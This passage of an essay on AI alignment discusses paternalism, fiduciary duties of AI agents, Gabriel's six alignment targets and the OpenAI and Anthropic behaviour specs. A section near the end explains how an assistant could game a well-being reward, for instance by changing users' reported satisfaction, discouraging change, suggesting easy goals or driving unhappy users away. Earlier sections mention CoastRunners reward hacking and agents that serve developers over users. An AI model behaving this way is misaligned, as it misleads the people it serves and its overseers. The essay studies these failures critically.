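These are mistakes about patients in general. A doctor who is wrong about the average may still understand the woman in front of him after a good conversation, so the table doesn't show how many patients got the wrong treatment.

Randomized trials suggest that some patients would choose differently if they had more help with the decision. *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* (Mulley and colleagues, 2012) describes a British trial for abnormal menstrual bleeding in which doctors operated on 48% of women who had the usual care, and on 38% of those who had used a decision aid and discussed their preferences in an interview. In a Canadian trial for heart disease, a decision aid reduced the share of patients who preferred surgery from 75% to 58%. So perhaps one patient in ten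 in the first trial, and one in six in the second, would have chosen differently with more help. Because patients were assigned at random, it is hard to attribute differences this large to the kind of patient who wants information. However, Mulley had a financial stake in decision aids, and a patient who changes her mind may have been right the first time.

Mulley and colleagues recommend that a doctor start from data on what similar patients want, explain the options, watch how the patient reacts, and recommend something only once he understands her priorities. The recommendation then draws on both the doctor's greater knowledge of medicine and the patient's greater knowledge of what matters to her. Aethelred and his planner divided the work in a similar way, but neither thought to ask about Aethelred's heart.

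### The argument over "real interests"

Susan lacked information because nobody gave it to her. Political theorists have argued about whether whole groups can be wrong about their interests, and whether the people who benefit from the mistake may have kept them mistaken.

In *Political Argument* (1965), Brian Barry held that a policy is in someone's interests if it increases his opportunities to get whatever he wants. On this view, a voter can easily be wrong about his interests by misjudging what a tax will do, but his wants are not open to correction. William Connolly, in *The Terms of Political Discourse* (1974), proposed a more demanding test. One policy is more in a person's real interest than another if he would choose its results for himself after experiencing the results of both. Nobody can run this test on whole ways of life, for the reasons Sobel gave against the fully informed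 adviser, but it does let the person judge for himself.

Steven Lukes argued in *Power: A Radical View* (1974) that the most effective use of power is to shape what other people want, so that they never complain. He used Matthew Crenson's study of two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana. East Chicago began to control its air pollution in 1949, but Gary, where one large company dominated the economy, waited until 1962. The company hardly had to campaign against controls, because for years almost nobody in Gary raised the matter. Lukes thought it safe to assume that people would rather not breathe poisoned air, and took their silence as a sign of the company's power.

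This explanation seems right for air pollution, but it is dangerous as a general method. If a theorist assumes that people who agree with him are right and people who disagree have been manipulated, nothing they say can count against him. Isaiah Berlin warned in 1958 that a ruler who claims to know what people's "real" selves want can ignore what they actually want and bully them in the name of those selves. Lukes was cautious about this, and looked for evidence of what people do when the pressure on them weakens.

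A theorist can think that people are mistaken about their interests without claiming the right to decide for them. If Lukes is right about Gary, the remedy is to publish the pollution figures and let the residents vote without fear for their jobs, which also protects them if he is wrong.

### Mill's case against paternalism

John Stuart Mill gave the best-known argument for leaving such decisions to the people they affect. In *On Liberty* (1859), he held that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others, and that the person's "own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant." He accepted that others may warn the person, argue with him and beg him to reconsider.

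Mill argued that a person cares more about his own well-being than almost anyone else does, and knows far more about his own feelings and circumstances. Society has to rely on general assumptions, which may be false or may not fit him, so when it interferes it will probably do so in the wrong place. Choosing also develops a person's judgement and character, and people discover better ways to live by trying different ones. These last two would be reasons not to interfere even if officials were excellent judges.

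Mill allowed intervention when someone doesn't know the danger. If a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, an official may pull him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. By the same reasoning, a pharmacist should tell Lonnie, the dehydrated traveller, what milk will do to him and then let him buy it. Mill also excluded children from his principle and, much less defensibly, people he called "barbarians". He thought despotism over them was legitimate if it improved them. Mill had spent most of his career at the East India Company, which ruled much of India, so Berlin's warning applies to him too.

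The studies of relatives and doctors support Mill's view that outsiders are often wrong, but they don't show that patients judge well. In an American study that Mulley and colleagues cite, nearly 90% of patients having a planned procedure to open a narrowed heart artery thought it would reduce their risk of a heart attack, which it does not. Sarah Conly, in *Against Autonomy* (2013), uses evidence of such errors to argue that governments should sometimes ban harmful choices, such as smoking, because bans help people achieve what they themselves want. Her argument is persuasive for smokers who wish they could stop, but a ban also applies to those who have thought about it and would rather smoke.

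Gerald Dworkin suggested in 1972 that some paternalism is like insurance. People who know they may one day make a dangerous, irreversible mistake could reasonably agree in advance to let others stop them, much as participants in the *Digital Addiction* experiment set limits on their own phones. This argument justifies restrictions people have accepted, but it is weaker for restrictions a theorist thinks they would have accepted.

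Feinberg defended a narrower position, often called soft paternalism. Others may stop a person from harming himself if his choice is not really voluntary, or while they find out whether it is. English law on medical treatment works roughly this way, with capacity as the test. Two men may understand their situations almost equally well, but if only one has capacity, his refusal is final, while a judge weighs the other's refusal against everything else. Mr B's case shows that a judge can reduce this difference by giving great weight to what a person without capacity wants.

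### Duties of loyalty and care

Surrogates and judges can make honest mistakes. A trustee or financial planner may also be tempted to use her position for her own benefit. The law deals with this risk through fiduciary duties. A fiduciary is someone who has undertaken to act for another person and has discretion over matters important to that person, who cannot easily check what the fiduciary does.

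The duty of loyalty requires someone acting for another person to put that person's interests ahead of her own and to avoid conflicts between the two. A trustee who invests the trust's money in a venture from which she profits breaks this duty even if the investment does well, because nobody can rely on a judgement made under such a conflict. Aethelred's planner would also have broken it by recommending a pension because it paid a commission. The duty of care requires the person acting to be competent and to find out what she needs to know. The planner could have broken this duty by recommending a pension without asking about Aethelred's health.

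When a person's wishes conflict with his good, which one to serve depends mostly on the role of whoever is acting for him, since neither duty settles the question. An agent in the legal sense, such as someone hired to sell a house, must generally follow the client's lawful instructions even if she thinks them foolish. A trustee must usually judge for herself what will benefit the beneficiary, within the terms of the trust.

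### AI agents and the companies behind them

Lawyers have begun to ask whether an AI system that books trips and makes purchases should owe such duties. In *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), Mark Riedl and Deven Desai argue that developers should train AI agents to be loyal to the user except where that would mean breaking the law. They are concerned about agents that put the developer's values ahead of the user's interests. Suppose a developer distrusts second-hand sellers and trains its shopping agent to avoid them. The commuter who wants a laptop gets a good one within her budget and is satisfied, but she paid $200 more than she needed to and never finds out. A human agent who did this without telling her would have been disloyal.

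Agency law is difficult to apply to software. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) summarises three problems that the legal scholar Noam Kolt identified: it is hard to tell what an AI agent knows and therefore ought to disclose, its authority may be unclear, and it may not act in the user's best interests. The survey also covers a proposal for "law-following" AI agents that refuse illegal orders even from the people they serve, and another to give AI agents limited legal personhood so they can make contracts and take responsibility for their conduct.

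In a later paper, *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026), Desai and Riedl argue against applying agency law directly. The law controls human agents partly through incentives and penalties, and they think software needs a different approach. They would use agency law as a list of harms to prevent and goals to meet, then look for engineering solutions. For example, a shop's ordering system could reject any purchase above a limit set by the user, whatever the AI agent's goals. But a spending limit would not have saved the commuter her $200. Desai and Riedl accept that current computer science lacks concepts of loyalty and conflicts of interest, and they want developers to include them in training.

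In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) would place the duties on the developer. The developer chooses an assistant's training, memory and personality and can change them at any time. Users can't inspect these choices but come to rely on them over months. Lange thinks a company that builds an assistant to seem attentive and concerned has in effect undertaken to act for its users, whatever its terms of service say.

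On this account, a company that trains an assistant to keep people talking breaks its duty of loyalty even if nobody is harmed. It must remove the conflict of interest if it can. Otherwise it must keep the conflict from affecting its decisions, for instance by separating the staff responsible for engagement from those who design the assistant's behaviour and by allowing independent reviews. If it can do neither, it must stop the activity. The duty of care would require the company to look for harms that build up too slowly for a user to notice, such as a delusion that grows over weeks. Lange admits that this means watching users more closely, which gives the company more power over them. A duty of candour would require it to tell users about important changes in advance.

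In 2019, Lina Khan and David Pozen objected to a similar proposal for online platforms. They argued that a company that makes money from its users' attention has a conflict built into its business, and that its directors also owe duties to shareholders. In their view, the duty would be hard to enforce for millions of users, and calling companies fiduciaries might discourage governments from passing stronger laws. In response, Lange covers only assistants that people use over long periods and presents the duties as an addition to regulation. The conflict remains, and if engagement can't be separated from how a company trains its assistant, Lange's own rule would require the company to stop.

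Lange's fourth duty, good faith, raises Mill's objection again. Suppose a developer decides that users would be better off with an assistant that disagrees with them more. It expects to lose some business, but announces the change in advance and makes it. Lange thinks this is wrong even if the developer is right about what is good for users, because they did not agree to its view of their good. The developer should have a stronger justification than usual and consider letting users keep the old behaviour. Oddly, the same developer could have built a disagreeable assistant from the start without breaching any duty, so good faith protects what users already expect more than it protects their freedom from paternalism.

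The duties of loyalty and good faith can also conflict. When OpenAI withdrew its flattering update to GPT-4o, some users may have lost an assistant they preferred. Loyalty requires a company to correct flattery that results from its own interest in engagement, but if the company simply thinks flattery is bad for people who enjoy it, good faith counts against changing the assistant without their agreement. Lange acknowledges that a developer has to judge whether users really prefer something or cannot see what it is doing to them, and suggests that independent reviewers should be able to check that judgement. Such reviewers would have no interest in keeping users engaged, but they would still have to work out which users would, on reflection, want an assistant that told them they were wrong.

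## Proposals and published rules for an artificial agent's objective

A developer that stops training its assistant to flatter people has to give it another objective. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, divide this job into three steps: working out what the principal's goals are, conveying them to the AI system, and getting the system to turn them into the right actions. They think the first step is hard because people's goals are often vague and conflict with each other. But a system could complete all three steps and still harm its principal, because what she wants may be bad for her. For example, a machine that correctly learned that Lonnie wanted milk and brought him some would have completed all three, even though the milk was bad for him.

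### From instructions to values

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, compares six things an AI system could aim to follow: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests or values. He considers them in this order, finding a fault in each that the next might fix.

A system that only follows instructions will follow them literally. King Midas got exactly what he asked for when everything he touched turned to gold. Gabriel's modern example is a program that researchers trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game, CoastRunners, and that went round in circles collecting points without ever finishing the race. The score was a stand-in for what the researchers wanted, and Gabriel warns that even a nearly correct stand-in can lead to disaster when a powerful system pursues it.

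The system should therefore do what the person *intends*. In 2020 this was a serious technical challenge, because knowing what people mean takes a good grasp of language and culture. Language models now usually understand ordinary requests, so Gabriel's other objections are more pressing. A person can intend something foolish, misinformed or cruel, and a fast-moving system will face choices about which nobody has formed an intention.

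A system can infer what people would want next from what they choose. Gabriel repeats the familiar problem that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, and adds that people's choices reveal little about rare situations such as emergencies, where a wrong guess may matter most. He also raises three moral objections to relying on revealed preferences: people choose things that harm them, they have preferences, some of them malicious, about how others should live, and people who have had little adapt by wanting less.

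Informed preferences leave out the mistakes that come from ignorance and bad reasoning. But to find them, the designer has to correct the choices he observes rather than take them as given. Gabriel also cites David Hume's view that a perfectly informed and logical person could still want anything, including to harm himself or others. Some philosophers reply that reason rules out worthless aims such as counting blades of grass, but they disagree about which aims it rules out, and others deny that it rules out any.

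Gabriel thinks people agree much more about what makes a life go well. Health, security, education, friendship, autonomy and self-worth appear in most accounts, and researchers can collect data on them. A system that served people's interests would not help them harm themselves. He suggests, as a rough limit on acceptable use, that AI should not act against human interests.

Agreement about the list is a better reason to adopt that limit than to have the system aim at a person's interests. Two people can agree that sleep and income are both good for someone and still disagree about whether she should take a night job. A system that aims at her greatest good has to settle that disagreement, but one that only has to avoid damaging her health may not need to.

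Gabriel has different reasons for calling interests incomplete. Stealing may be in someone's interest, but that doesn't entitle him to steal. A society should not punish an innocent person to prevent a riot, even if the punishment would serve the collective interest. A system that serves interests also needs principles for weighing one person's claims against another's and for deciding whether future people and animals count. It may also miss things that matter apart from anyone's interests, which some people think is true of the natural environment.

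Gabriel therefore ends with values, meaning that the system does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines this. Moral principles can combine the other targets. Mill's principle, for example, lets people direct their own lives as long as they don't harm others. The difficulty is choosing the principles and deciding who chooses them. He thinks the task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse, rather than to discover the true morality and program it in.

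These reasons for going beyond interests all concern something other than the person's own good, so they don't settle what a system should do when her decision is bad for her and affects nobody else. Gabriel's list of interests includes autonomy, which gives the system some reason to respect her decision, but the other interests on the list can outweigh it.

### An angry resignation letter

Suppose Ruth, a night nurse at a care home, gets home furious because her manager has blamed her for someone else's mistake. She tells her AI assistant to write a letter resigning, effective tonight, and to tell the manager exactly what she thinks of him. The assistant can read her email and her contract. It finds four resignation letters she never sent. Her contract requires a month's notice and entitles her to a £1,500 bonus, which she has forgotten about, if she is still employed in three weeks. She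 has slept badly for a year and blames the job. If she doesn't turn up tomorrow, one carer will be alone with 30 residents.

| What the assistant follows | What it might do |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Write a letter that resigns from tonight and includes every insult she has used about the manager |
| Intentions | Write a short, sharp letter that gets her out of the job and makes the reason clear |
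| Revealed preferences | Save the letter with the other four and expect her to go to work tomorrow |
| Informed preferences | Date the letter so that she collects the bonus first |
| Interests | Encourage her to leave, but less abruptly, and to see a doctor about her sleep |
| Values | Help her resign with enough notice for the home to find cover |

If the assistant follows her intentions instead of her instructions, only the wording changes. If it follows her revealed preferences, it starts to doubt whether she wants to resign at all. Her behaviour cannot settle the question, because four unsent letters may mean that she would rather keep the job, that she is afraid of her manager, or that writing letters calms her down.

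An assistant that acts on Ruth's informed preferences has to guess what she would do if she were calmer and remembered the bonus. She might wait, or she might think £1,500 too little for three more weeks with this man. If the assistant quietly changes the date, it makes that decision for her, when it could mention the bonus and let her decide.

If the job is making Ruth ill, resigning tonight while she is angry may serve her interests better than going back did on all those calm mornings. An assistant serving her interests would therefore not necessarily talk her out of resigning. An adviser who always tells angry people to wait until the next day will keep some of them in jobs they ought to leave.

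The residents count in their own right only when the assistant follows values. Under the other targets, they count only to the extent that Ruth cares about them or would suffer if she abandoned them.

The six answers differ less if the assistant only drafts the letter. It can write what Ruth meant, mention the bonus and the residents in two sentences, and leave the rest to her. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* similarly recommends that an assistant ask questions when it needs to, point out options the user has not considered, and still give a recommendation if the user wants one and it knows enough. Ruth sees a choice between resigning and putting up with her manager, but she could also take sick leave, file a complaint or ask for a transfer.

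If she tells the assistant to *send* the letter, it can't follow all six targets at once, and she can't take the letter back. Even a draft can do harm if she sends it unchanged. Some of Claude's users seem to have sent messages this way and later regretted them.

### Trying to do what a person wants

In his 2018 essay *Clarifying "AI alignment"*, Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, proposed a modest aim that is often called intent alignment. He defined an AI as aligned with a person if it is trying to do what she wants it to do. If an assistant buys her apples because it thinks she likes them, when she actually prefers oranges, it still counts as aligned because it was trying to do what she wanted.

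The main attraction of this approach is that the designer doesn't have to write down everything that is good for people. An assistant trying to do what Ruth wants will also let her correct it, because she wants to be able to, so its early mistakes about her need not be permanent. The approach also separates two kinds of failure that need different repairs. Better information would help the assistant that bought apples, but it would make an assistant with bad aims more dangerous.

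Christiano acknowledged that the word "wants" is the weak point, and he regarded working out what it means as part of the problem. Ruth wants to send the letter tonight, and she also wants to keep her nursing career. An assistant that served either desire could be trying to do what she wants. If it gives priority to whatever she would want on reflection, then "what she wants" means her informed preferences.

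An assistant of this kind will also help people whose aims are bad for others, unless something else stops it. Korinek and Balwit call alignment with the operator "direct" and alignment with everyone affected "social". In one of their examples, a man builds a recommendation system to maximise engagement on a social network, finds that it is making politics more polarised, and carries on. The system does what he wants, so the failure is one of social alignment. They think such failures call for laws and social norms as well as better engineering.

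### What people would want if they knew more

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made the much more ambitious proposal that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", but only where people's improved wishes agree. His example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. A helpful person would not simply give him box A.

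He gave two main reasons. An AI that locked in people's present values would also lock in their moral mistakes, much as one built in ancient Athens might have preserved slavery. And if the AI served everyone's improved wishes, groups would have less reason to fight over whose values its builders put in.

Yudkowsky saw that some extrapolations go much further than others. Fred would ask for box B once he saw what was inside, and Ruth might wait three weeks once she heard about the bonus. But suppose that Ruth, after ten years of reflection, would forgive her manager and think her own anger childish. An assistant that acted on that prediction tonight would be acting on the wishes of someone Ruth may never become and would not recognise.

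The problems with Railton's fully informed adviser also apply to coherent extrapolated volition, since the result may depend on what a person learns first. These problems arise for every person alive, and nobody knows how much people's improved wishes would agree. Nor could anyone check the answer, because those best placed to judge it would be people's improved selves, which don't exist. Yudkowsky later said that coherent extrapolated volition was too complicated to be the aim of the first advanced AI, and he never meant it as a rule for a personal assistant.

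### The duties of a role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton argue that preferences are the wrong starting point for alignment. People often construct their preferences from values such as loyalty or fairness, and a ranking of options leaves out the reasons behind it. Some values may also not be comparable on a single scale. The paper proposes that an AI system should instead follow norms that suit its social role and that the people it affects would negotiate and agree on.

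Ruth's request shows the appeal of this. A typist would type the letter, and might ask whether Ruth was sure. A union representative would check her contract and tell her about the bonus, and a counsellor would ask about her sleep. Each could do the job well without knowing everything that is good for Ruth. The role also limits what each may do, since a typist who rewrote the letter for Ruth's own good would be overstepping. The law already varies duties by role when it treats an agent differently from a trustee.

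However, a general-purpose assistant may be all three within ten minutes, and it belongs to no profession that has long worked out what its members owe their clients. An established role can also have bad norms. When Donald Oken surveyed doctors at a Chicago hospital in 1961, about nine in ten preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can answer that patients would never have agreed to this rule, and that their proposal includes negotiation for this reason. But AI companies write most of the rules for their assistants, and a nurse in Ruth's position has little influence over what they write.

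### A mode for the long term

Two proposals from 2026 try to bring people's interests into an agent's training. In the usual method, raters pick the better of two replies, and training makes replies like it more likely. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, think this works well for coding or summarising, where a person can judge the result at once, but fails for advice about someone's life. They imagine a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone who may not be interested in him. "They're probably just busy" is reasonable to tell him once. Hearing it for weeks keeps him from facing the truth, but no rating of a single reply would reveal this.

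One proposal is for AI companies to offer at least one optional mode trained and tested for users' long-term well-being. In that mode, the user would choose whether the assistant acts as a "concierge" that does what she asks, a "collaborator" that thinks the problem through with her, or a "coach" that challenges her. If Ruth asked for a letter, the concierge would write it, the collaborator might first ask what she hoped it would achieve, and the coach might point out that it was her fifth.

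Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google, describe a broader problem in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*. They use "alignment myopia" for the habit of training AI on people's immediate preferences and paying too little attention to later consequences. They look for such consequences in people's thinking, relationships, emotions and sense of self. They cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which AI made the doctors more productive at first, but their expertise gradually eroded. A doctor rating the AI's help after each case would have had no reason to give it a lower rating.

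Their review also includes good long-term effects. Rehearsing a difficult conversation with an AI can make a person more confident in the real one, and AI companions can reduce chronic loneliness in people who already have some social life. These findings make it hard to say whether assistants do more harm than good over time. They still support the diagnosis, because a training method that uses only immediate reactions cannot distinguish good long-term effects from bad ones.

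### How later outcomes could enter training

Anderson and colleagues describe three kinds of training signal, some much harder to collect than others. The easiest scores each reply for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as inviting the user to consider someone else's point of view. Researchers would first have to show that these features lead to better outcomes. The hardest compares whole conversations by how people feel about them weeks later, and trains the model towards those that left people with less regret or greater clarity.

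Between these lies a model that predicts the eventual outcome from the conversation so far. Let $\Phi(s_t)$ be its prediction at turn *t*. The developer can add the change in the prediction to whatever reward $r_t$ the assistant gets at that turn:

$$r'_t = r_t + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

Suppose Ruth has agreed to answer a survey in three weeks, which will score the outcome from 0 to 100.

| Event | Prediction afterwards | Reward |
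|---|---|---|
| Ruth makes her request | 50 | |
| The assistant drafts the letter without comment | 40 | −10 |
| It mentions the bonus | 60 | +20 |
| It tells her to calm down | 55 | −5 |
| Three weeks later, her survey gives a score of 70 | | 70 − 55 = +15 |

The rewards add up to 20, her actual score of 70 minus the initial prediction of 50, because the predictions in between cancel out. Since the 50 was fixed before the assistant replied, the conversation with the best real outcome still gets the highest total reward, but the assistant now gets some feedback at every turn.

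The cancelling works only if Ruth answers the survey. If she never does and the developer uses the predictions alone, the total is 55 − 50 = 5, and the assistant earns reward for conversations that the predictor scores highly. This is a serious limitation because many people will probably ignore such surveys. The technique also only helps to distribute credit, as Anderson and colleagues point out, so somebody still has to decide what the survey should measure.

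### Why credit is hard to assign

In the three weeks before Ruth's survey, her manager may apologise, a friend may offer her a job, or she may catch flu. If she then reports feeling better, the developer must work out whether the assistant helped and, if so, which of its replies did. Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem. Denton and colleagues add that diary studies and long-running surveys are hard to run on a large scale, and that their results usually arrive after training has finished.

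A rough calculation shows the size of the problem. If raters prefer one kind of reply 60% of the time, about 200 comparisons are enough for a good chance of detecting it. Suppose that the other kind would raise users' well-being three weeks later by 0.02 standard deviations. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small at the usual threshold, the number of people needed in each of two randomly chosen groups is about

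$$\frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{0.02^2} \approx 39{,}000$$

A company with hundreds of millions of users could run a trial with 78,000 people to choose between two versions of an assistant, but it could not run one for each of the many thousands of replies it uses in training. Follow-up surveys therefore seem more practical for testing finished models than for teaching a model what to say at each turn. Anderson and colleagues would also start by testing finished models.

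### How an assistant could game a well-being score

According to Denton and colleagues, early recommendation systems maximised clicks and views, and later ones aimed at "long-term value". But companies mostly measured this by whether people kept coming back, which can reward a system for addicting them. Asking people how their lives are going would be an improvement, though an assistant could learn to raise the ratings they give without doing them much good.

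The artificial agent could change Ruth's answers while her life stays the same. If it convinces her that every job is as bad as hers, she may report being more satisfied and stay in her job. Similarly, Alice, in Carroll and colleagues' example, would have rated her soothing assistant highly.

A survey about regret is biased towards caution. If Ruth resigns and runs short of money, she will regret it within three weeks and may blame the assistant. If she stays and slowly gets more ill, she may never connect her illness with their conversation. An assistant rewarded for low regret at three weeks would learn to advise people against change. One rewarded for users' progress towards their goals could learn to suggest easy goals. If the people whose lives go worst stop answering surveys, the average score will rise, so an assistant could also be rewarded for driving them away.

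Training strengthens whatever happens to raise the score, so none of this requires the assistant to plan to cheat. Anderson and colleagues recommend keeping helpfulness, truthfulness and support for the user's own choices as separate targets, and setting limits on failures such as unjustified agreement and manipulation. They also want companies to publish what each mode optimises for and to repeat tests after every major update. A company could go further and keep one measure, such as how well people sleep, out of training. If users' survey scores rose while their sleep got worse, the company would have reason to suspect that the assistant was gaming the survey.

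### Whether choosing the mode prevents paternalism

Anderson and colleagues accept that a mode built around well-being could impose its designers' values. They reply that users choose the mode, hear a brief reason when the assistant disagrees with them, and can overrule it or switch it off. They admit that defaults and labels can still steer people, and say that someone should audit these too.

This protects people's freedom, but it limits the good the mode can do, because someone who is grateful to an assistant for confirming her false suspicions would have no reason to ask for one that challenges her. Ruth might choose the coach on a calm Sunday and switch to the concierge as soon as she wants her letter written. A delay before the switch took effect, like the one in the *Digital Addiction* experiment, might help her if she had agreed to it in advance.

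### OpenAI's Model Spec

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. The company organised the Model Spec around faithfulness to human intent, which it calls the foundation, along with harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI describes supporting human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

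OpenAI addresses a case very like Ruth's. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which the company rejects two kinds of model. One follows instructions literally or seeks immediate approval, and so fails people in situations they did not foresee. The other "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" and so replaces their judgment with its own. OpenAI says the model should consider how a user might respond to relevant facts, overlooked consequences or a chance to think. A user might, for example, come to regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility when appropriate, but it must not treat its prediction of her decision "as a decision the user has already made".

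In Gabriel's terms, OpenAI wants its models to use informed preferences in choosing what to mention and intentions in choosing what to do. Mowshowitz says more bluntly that the model should warn people that they are being idiots and then let them go ahead. If Ruth asked for her letter, the model could mention the bonus and suggest that she reread the letter in the morning. If she still wanted to send it, the model should help her, unless one of OpenAI's safety limits applied.

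In March 2026, OpenAI explained this restraint by saying that it sees benefiting humanity as the company's goal and does not want its models to pursue that goal on their own. If it trained models to obey only instructions that fit its view of what is good for society, it would be deciding moral questions for a vast number of people. Models instead follow a chain of command, in which OpenAI sets limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the work within what OpenAI and the developers allow.

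This is a good reason not to overrule users, but OpenAI still has to make some judgments about what is good for them. A model that raises considerations "when appropriate" needs a way to tell which ones matter. It could tell Ruth about the bonus, the residents, her sleep, her career or the legal risk of insulting her manager in writing. She will stop reading if it lists them all, so it has to pick a few, and that requires judging what is important to her. The company's own interests can also affect the choice. The previous version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), included protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its stated aims, and a warning that does this may not be the one Ruth needs.

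Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. The angry email seems to be one of these, since nearly everyone agrees that a friend should say "are you sure?" A harder case is a user who is calm, has thought about her decision for a month and is still making a mistake. Under the general rule, the model may advise her but must leave the decision to her. It is less clear how often the model should repeat its advice.

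凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, notes that, by OpenAI's account, its current models do not yet fully follow the new version of the Model Spec. The company is exploring training methods that would help them learn the document's principles.

### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic published a new constitution for its assistant, Claude, in January 2026. Anthropic explains at length what it hopes Claude will care about and leaves most of the details to Claude's judgment. Mowshowitz contrasts Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action, and thinks OpenAI's revision has, if anything, made the two approaches more different.

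In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks Claude to pay attention to what a person is asking for, the deeper aim behind the request, and the unstated standards she expects a reply to meet. Claude should also respect her right to make decisions about her own life, and give weight to her long-term flourishing as well as her immediate interests. If a user says his boss will fire him unless he fixes some code, Claude should help with the code, but it may also notice his stress and consider whether to mention it.

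Well-being therefore has a more direct place in Claude's instructions than in the passages that Mowshowitz quotes from OpenAI. OpenAI's models raise a possible regret to help the user reflect, whereas Claude is supposed to care how the user's life goes. If Ruth had complained about her manager every night for a month, Claude would have a reason to bring up her sleep even if she never asked about it. OpenAI's models might do the same, since OpenAI's value of care includes attending to people's circumstances. The two assistants may therefore behave more alike than their makers' explanations suggest.

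Anthropic limits how paternalistic Claude can be. If Claude disagrees with how someone wants to fix a bug, it can voice its concerns but should then fix it their way. If someone wants help with something legal that endangers only them, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally lean towards autonomy. Anthropic describes moralising and paternalism as disrespectful, and counts flattery and encouraging isolation as failures of care. Claude must not manipulate people even for their own good. If it would be uncomfortable telling someone how it was influencing them, something has probably gone wrong. For instance, it could not delay Ruth's letter until morning by pretending to have trouble with her email.

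Under Anthropic's informed-preference test, a person's reliance on Claude is acceptable if they would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn programming, and Claude can write it for them. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about them having other people to turn to. This is sensible advice, but it requires Claude to predict what a person would endorse, and OpenAI warns its models not to mistake that kind of prediction for a decision. To guard against wrong predictions, Anthropic requires Claude to be open about its concerns and let the person answer them.

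Both sets of rules help least when someone already knows the facts. Suppose Darwall's depressed man tells his assistant he is staying in bed again tonight and asks it to recommend a film. He knows that seeing his friends would be better for him, so reminding him adds nothing new. Claude might suggest that he message one of them, and OpenAI's model might ask whether he would like company. If he says no, each should recommend a film. The coach that Anderson and colleagues propose could press him harder, but only if he had chosen it beforehand and left it switched on.
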